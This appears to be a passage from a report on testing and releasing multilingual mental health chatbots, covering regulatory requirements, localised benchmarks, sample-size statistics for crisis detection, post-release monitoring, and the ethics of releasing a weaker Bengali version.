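Most of these documents ask in some form for evidence from the people a tool will serve, and leave the amount to somebody's judgement:

| Source | What it asks for | What it leaves open | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1557, translation | Human review of important machine translations | How accurate a chatbot's direct replies must be | HHS |
| Section 1557, decision tools | Reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination | How large a gap between languages is acceptable | HHS |
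| Equality Act, public bodies | Due regard to equality, including enquiries about bias | What result is good enough | Courts |
| WHO guidance | Published audits by type of user | Which languages, and how many users in each | Nobody, unless a government adopts it |
| Psychologists' Ethics Code | Validity established in the population tested | How many people, and how similar to the patient | The association and licensing boards |
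| NICE evidence standards | Attention to inequalities and bias | Which languages need separate evidence | Buyers, through contracts |

The missing number matters in practice. Suppose one clinic tests a chatbot on 20 Bengali messages that show suicide risk, another tests it on 300, and the chatbot catches every one both times. Each clinic could report that it had validated the tool in Bengali with no misses. But a tool that misses 14% of such messages would still pass the smaller test about one time in 20. To have the same chance of passing the larger test, a tool could miss only 1%.

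A regulation should not set one minimum number of test cases for all tools, because a breathing exercise needs less evidence than a suicide assessment. A requirement of 300 confirmed cases might also keep every tool out of a language with few speakers and fewer clinicians, and developers could meet it by collecting the 300 easiest messages they can find. These problems don't justify having no numerical requirement. HHS or NICE could require a provider to state, for each language it offers, how many true cases it tested, who wrote and labelled them, and the highest miss rate consistent with the result. A clinic that had tested only 20 messages would then have to disclose how uncertain its result was.

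## Testing and releasing a tool language by language

The legal minimums set no target for a developer who adds Bengali to a mental health chatbot. The developer has to decide what to test, how many tests are enough and what to offer if the results are poor. Researchers have measured some effect for most of the usual steps, but they have nearly always measured it as a change in test scores. There is little evidence yet that any step reduces missed crises among real users.

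| Step | Measured so far | Still unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written by local speakers | They can change which model looks best | Better results for users |
| Localising an existing test | It corrects many individual verdicts but few rankings | Better results for users |
| Local training data | Higher scores in Japanese and Arabic | Fewer missed crises |
| Translation through English | Equal or better scores in several tests | Safety in live conversations |
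| Handover to a speaker of the language | Only indirect evidence, from the weekly calls in the STARS trial | Almost everything |
| Monitoring by language | One audit of real conversations, with no results by language | Whether it catches failures in time |

### Tests written by local speakers and clinicians

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes the fullest example of a community-built test, an Indian set of health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam called Samiksha. The researchers first interviewed five health organisations, four of which already ran chatbots. The organisations wanted a chatbot to handle dialects, ask for missing details before giving advice and direct people to nearby care. Fifteen native speakers then wrote 810 questions. One question, which a translated American test would be unlikely to include, was what to do when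 the older women at home say to breastfeed a newborn at once but the hospital doctors prevent it.

Native speakers also rated the replies of three models, and their ratings differed from those of model judges. GPT-4o's scores for individual replies correlated with theirs at only about 0.13. The speakers preferred Alibaba's Qwen3, but GPT-4o rated the Indian model Sarvam-M higher, so a developer relying on GPT-4o would have picked the model the speakers liked less. The speakers said they found accuracy hard to judge, which is a reason to have clinicians score it separately.

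This method would need changes for mental health. Most of the questions were not urgent. The people who wrote them were aged 19 to 36 and used chatbots regularly, and nearly all had a university education, so few of them would know how, for example, a desperate 60-year-old farmer talks.

Crisis services are a better source of such language, if they can share it safely. For *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026) worked with Lebanon's national suicide prevention line. Software at the helpline transcribed the Levantine Arabic recordings and removed names, so only text left the building. Trained operators had recorded answers to standard questions about suicidal thoughts, and these served as labels for the calls. But only 383 of the 987 transcripts had labels and translations complete enough to use.

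### Localising an existing test

Localising an existing test takes less work than building a new one. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 conversations from HealthBench, an international test in which doctors wrote scoring criteria for each case. An LLM drafted the Japanese version with cited sources, a specialist accepted or changed each item, and two other doctors reviewed the result. The team then tested 18 models on both the localised version and a plain machine translation.

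One case, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, concerned acute chest pain. The translated criteria still required Brazil's emergency numbers, so none of 54 replies met the criterion on calling for help. When the criterion listed Japan's number, 119, instead, 48 met it. The localised version also replaced American helplines with a Japanese health ministry resource. A translated mental health test that kept the original helplines could mark a chatbot down for giving a suicidal person in Osaka the right one.

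The average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the models' ranking stayed much the same. But when the researchers graded identical replies with both versions of the criteria, the verdict changed for 17.7% of the reworded criteria, compared with 7.3% when they graded unchanged criteria twice. A developer could therefore use a translated test to choose a model with some confidence, but should not use it to decide whether the model's advice is safe in Japan. Average scores on the psychological support cases barely changed, which may mean that few of their criteria depended on local services or that corrections in opposite directions cancelled out.

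The specialists had to rewrite only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch, but the first specialist missed a few errors, including a Japanese name for a service that does not exist in Japan. The budget was about 80 hours of doctors' time and 860,000 yen, or roughly one hour and 11,000 yen per case.

Developers who test with translated or simulated material should also take some precautions:

- Keep a small set that people wrote or translated. In a Greek mathematics test, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that a model scored 95.6% on human translations and 90.7% on machine translations. Versions of the model trained on text from the same model family as the translator did slightly better on the machine translations. Without the 250 human-translated items, the extra training would have looked more useful than it was.
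- Keep the test private. Uppadhyay and colleagues found signs that models had already seen the test in 67.9% of the model and language combinations they checked for one older public dataset, but in none for a newer Indian one.
- Have clinicians check simulated patients in each language, a step that Xu and Abdullah left out.

### Local training data and translation through English

Training on local text helps, at least for smaller models. Hisada and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with versions trained further on Japanese text. The further training raised the share of Japan-specific criteria met by 17 to 18 percentage points. A model four times as large gained only 6 to 8 points, so the largest commercial models would probably gain even less.

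Labelled examples can help even more. In Ma and colleagues' test, a large Arabic-focused model caught none of the 18 high-risk calls before extra training and 12 after training on 237 labelled calls.

Native examples are probably better than translated ones, but the evidence is thin. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a safety filter for Singapore that performed worse when its developers added plain translations to the training data. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025), a larger experiment at Nvidia, used an LLM to adapt English safety examples to eight other cultures before translating them. The resulting filter averaged 82.8 across several safety tests, compared with 81.7 for a filter trained on plain translations. That small gain is weak evidence about native data, because the adapted examples also began as English text and the method needed no human contributors.

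Training a model on a new language can also weaken its safety behaviour, even when the new examples are harmless, according to research cited by Lemofouet and colleagues. A developer who adds Bengali therefore has to repeat the safety tests in the languages the tool already supports.

Translating text into English first has sometimes worked as well as or better than using the original language, as it did with the Korean psychiatric notes. In Ma and colleagues' test, the best model for English translations caught 16 of the 18 high-risk calls. With so few calls, the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (about 67% to 97% for English and 44% to 84% for Arabic), and the two results come from different models. The researchers also excluded 29 calls because the translation was incomplete or malformed, which a live service could not do.

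*Lost without translation* (2025) reports a larger difference for phrases that describe mood in Indian languages. A model that read the original scripts classified 31% of them correctly, while the best method classified 84% correctly. But the best method used a different model and relied on English translations by bilingual experts, who would not be available during a chat. Developers should test both designs, with and without translation, in each language.

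### How many tests a claim of equal safety needs

If a chatbot's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it handles all of *n* independent test messages properly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives a failure rate of about 3/*n*, the 95% upper bound when no test fails. After 30 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be near 10%, and after 300 it could be near 1%. Even a 1% rate would mean 100 failures for every 10,000 people at risk.

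Comparing two languages takes more tests. For the usual standard of 5% two-sided significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number needed in each language is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can do this calculation.

| Appropriate replies in the two languages | Tests needed in each |
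|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | about 200 |
| 95% and 90% | about 430 |
| 99% and 97% | about 770 |
| 99% and 98% | about 2,320 |

A chatbot that replies appropriately 97% of the time fails three times as often as one that does so 99% of the time, but a test with 100 messages per language would usually not detect the difference.

Failing to find a difference therefore does not show that the versions are equally safe. No amount of testing can rule out every gap, however small, so the developer has to choose the largest gap it would accept and show that the real gap is smaller. If both versions actually respond appropriately 97% of the time, showing that the Bengali version is less than two percentage points worse takes about 1,140 tests per language.

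At the Japanese project's rate, localising 770 cases for one language would take doctors about 770 hours. At Samiksha's rates of 10 rupees per question and 20 per rating, 770 questions with one rating each would cost 23,100 rupees (a few hundred dollars), excluding training and supervision. Lay raters could write and screen many of the messages in a test of suicide risk, but they cannot replace clinicians.

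### Why repeated prompts are not independent

If a developer writes 30 test messages and has a model reword each one ten times, the resulting 300 messages provide much less evidence than 300 unrelated ones. A chatbot that misunderstands an idiom will probably fail most of the ten messages that contain it. Repeating a message word for word, as Xu and Hu's experiment did with questionnaire items, adds even less evidence.

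*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect with mathematics questions. When 100 questions came from 100 different templates, the typical chance variation in a model's score was 2.7 percentage points. With 10 variants from each of 10 templates, the variation was 9.2 points, and a standard 95% confidence interval contained the true score only about half the time.

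Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of variants per source and ρ measures how alike the results for variants are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For 300 messages made from 30 originals, all handled properly, this gives roughly:

| Similarity of variants (ρ) | Equivalent independent tests | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
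| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.04, as for coding tasks from one project | 220 | 1.4% |
| 0.74, as for Qiu's mathematics templates | 39 | 8% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

The right value for messages about suicide is unknown. Developers can't estimate it from a test without failures, because all the results are the same. They need earlier results that include some failures. The cautious choice is to count only the originals. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) similarly advises researchers to base sample sizes on distinct prompts or other independent units, rather than the number of responses.

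Published safety tests have this limit too. The 90 conversations in the study by Bentley and colleagues came from only ten fictional users. Messages written by one clinician may also resemble each other, so a Bengali test should have several authors from different regions, ages and backgrounds.

### Handover and monitoring after release

When a chatbot recognises a crisis in Bengali, the best next step may be to hand the user over to a person who reads Bengali. The Indian organisations asked for expert review and referral to nearby care, but no trial has compared a chatbot that hands users over to a speaker of their language with one that only shows a phone number. The STARS trial included weekly calls, but these were part of the treatment, not a response to emergencies. A developer can at least test this handover by sending simulated messages at different hours and recording how long a Bengali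 speaker takes to answer.

Tests before release also miss some failures, so a developer needs to keep tracking failures in each language afterwards. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, found repeated calls for guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring, so developers have no settled method to copy.

When an automatic filter flags a low share of conversations, there may be little danger or the filter may be missing many cases. California's referral counts have the same weakness. A filter's list of supported languages doesn't show which explanation is right. Sabadin and colleagues note that the makers of one filter report coverage of 119 languages, but that such filters rely heavily on machine-translated English data and independent tests of multilingual filters have been less reassuring.

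Clinicians who read the language therefore have to check some conversations that the filter did not flag. If they read 300 chosen at random and find no missed risk, up to about 1% of all unflagged conversations could still contain one. In a service with 500 unflagged Bengali conversations a week, that would be up to five people. Developers also need to repeat the tests after every model update and publish the results by language. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that only 4 of 23 recent model releases reported any multilingual safety results.

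### Whether to release a weaker version

If the tests show that the chatbot is clearly worse in Bengali than in English, people who favour releasing it anyway point first to the lack of alternatives. *AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots in Africa* (2026) reports that mental health often receives less than 1% of national health budgets, and that low-cost support looks attractive where there are few clinicians. If the tool helps people, offering it only in English widens the gap between people with more services and people with fewer. Withholding it may also push people towards an untested chatbot.

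Opponents reply that a weak tool can do harm that having no tool would not. A woman who hints at suicide and receives a cheerful list of sleep tips may conclude that her problem isn't serious and decide not to tell her sister. Opponents also object to a lower standard for some speakers even when the tool does more good than harm. Bengali speakers cannot see that English speakers get a safer product, so they cannot agree to the extra risk. A health service may also use the chatbot as a reason not to hire interpreters. The African review adds that users are unlikely to trust chatbots that developers have simply translated, so these tools may not bring the promised benefit either.

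Much of the dispute depends on what happens to the people the tool misses. Suppose it directs 60 of every 100 people at risk to help and misses the other 40. Compared with no tool, it does more good than harm unless the average harm to a person it misses is more than 1.5 times the average benefit to a person it directs to help. If it directed 90 to help, the harm would have to be more than nine times the benefit. Audits can count the misses, but no study has measured the average harm or the average benefit. Release looks much better if most of the people missed would have told nobody anyway than if they used the chatbot instead of talking to a relative or doctor.

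The fairness objection is strongest against a company that could afford to make its tool work equally well in each language. Unequal quality is a good reason to require the company to improve the Bengali version by a fixed date, especially because Bengali has so many speakers. It is a weak reason to withhold that version if it helps people, since withholding it does nothing by itself for Bengali speakers.

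### Fewer functions, warnings and human review

A developer can release a tool's features at different times in each language, because a breathing exercise is much less dangerous than a judgement about suicide risk. Where the chatbot handles a language less well, the developer could offer exercises and information that a clinician has read in full, together with a checked list of local crisis services. It could leave out diagnosis, severity ratings, medication advice and open-ended therapy until the chatbot passes tests for them in that language. This seems the best default, since users would keep most of the benefits that carry little risk.

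Instructing the model is not enough to enforce such limits. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested chatbots in simulated conversations with teenagers. Adding instructions suited to teenagers cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, but the chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect suicide risk in 52% of cases. They also broke limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse more often when the teenager pushed back. *SAFE-Teen* leaves multilingual conversations to future work, so a developer would have to test whether the same instructions work in Bengali, including when the user argues.

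Warnings are easy to add, but they leave users to judge the risk when they may be too distressed to do so. A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" doesn't help a user choose between languages. A useful warning would state in Bengali that the chatbot misses signs of danger more often in Bengali than in English, and name a service to contact instead. No one has tested whether distressed people read or act on such warnings. The warnings may be more useful to a clinic deciding whether to recommend the tool.

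Human review offers more protection and is most practical where there are few users. At five minutes each, 500 Bengali conversations a week would take about 42 hours to read, roughly one full-time job. Users would have to know that somebody reads what they write, and some would then say less. Review the next morning would come too late for an emergency, so the chatbot would still have to show the crisis list immediately. By confirming or correcting the chatbot's judgements, reviewers would also produce the labelled Bengali examples the developer needs to improve it.
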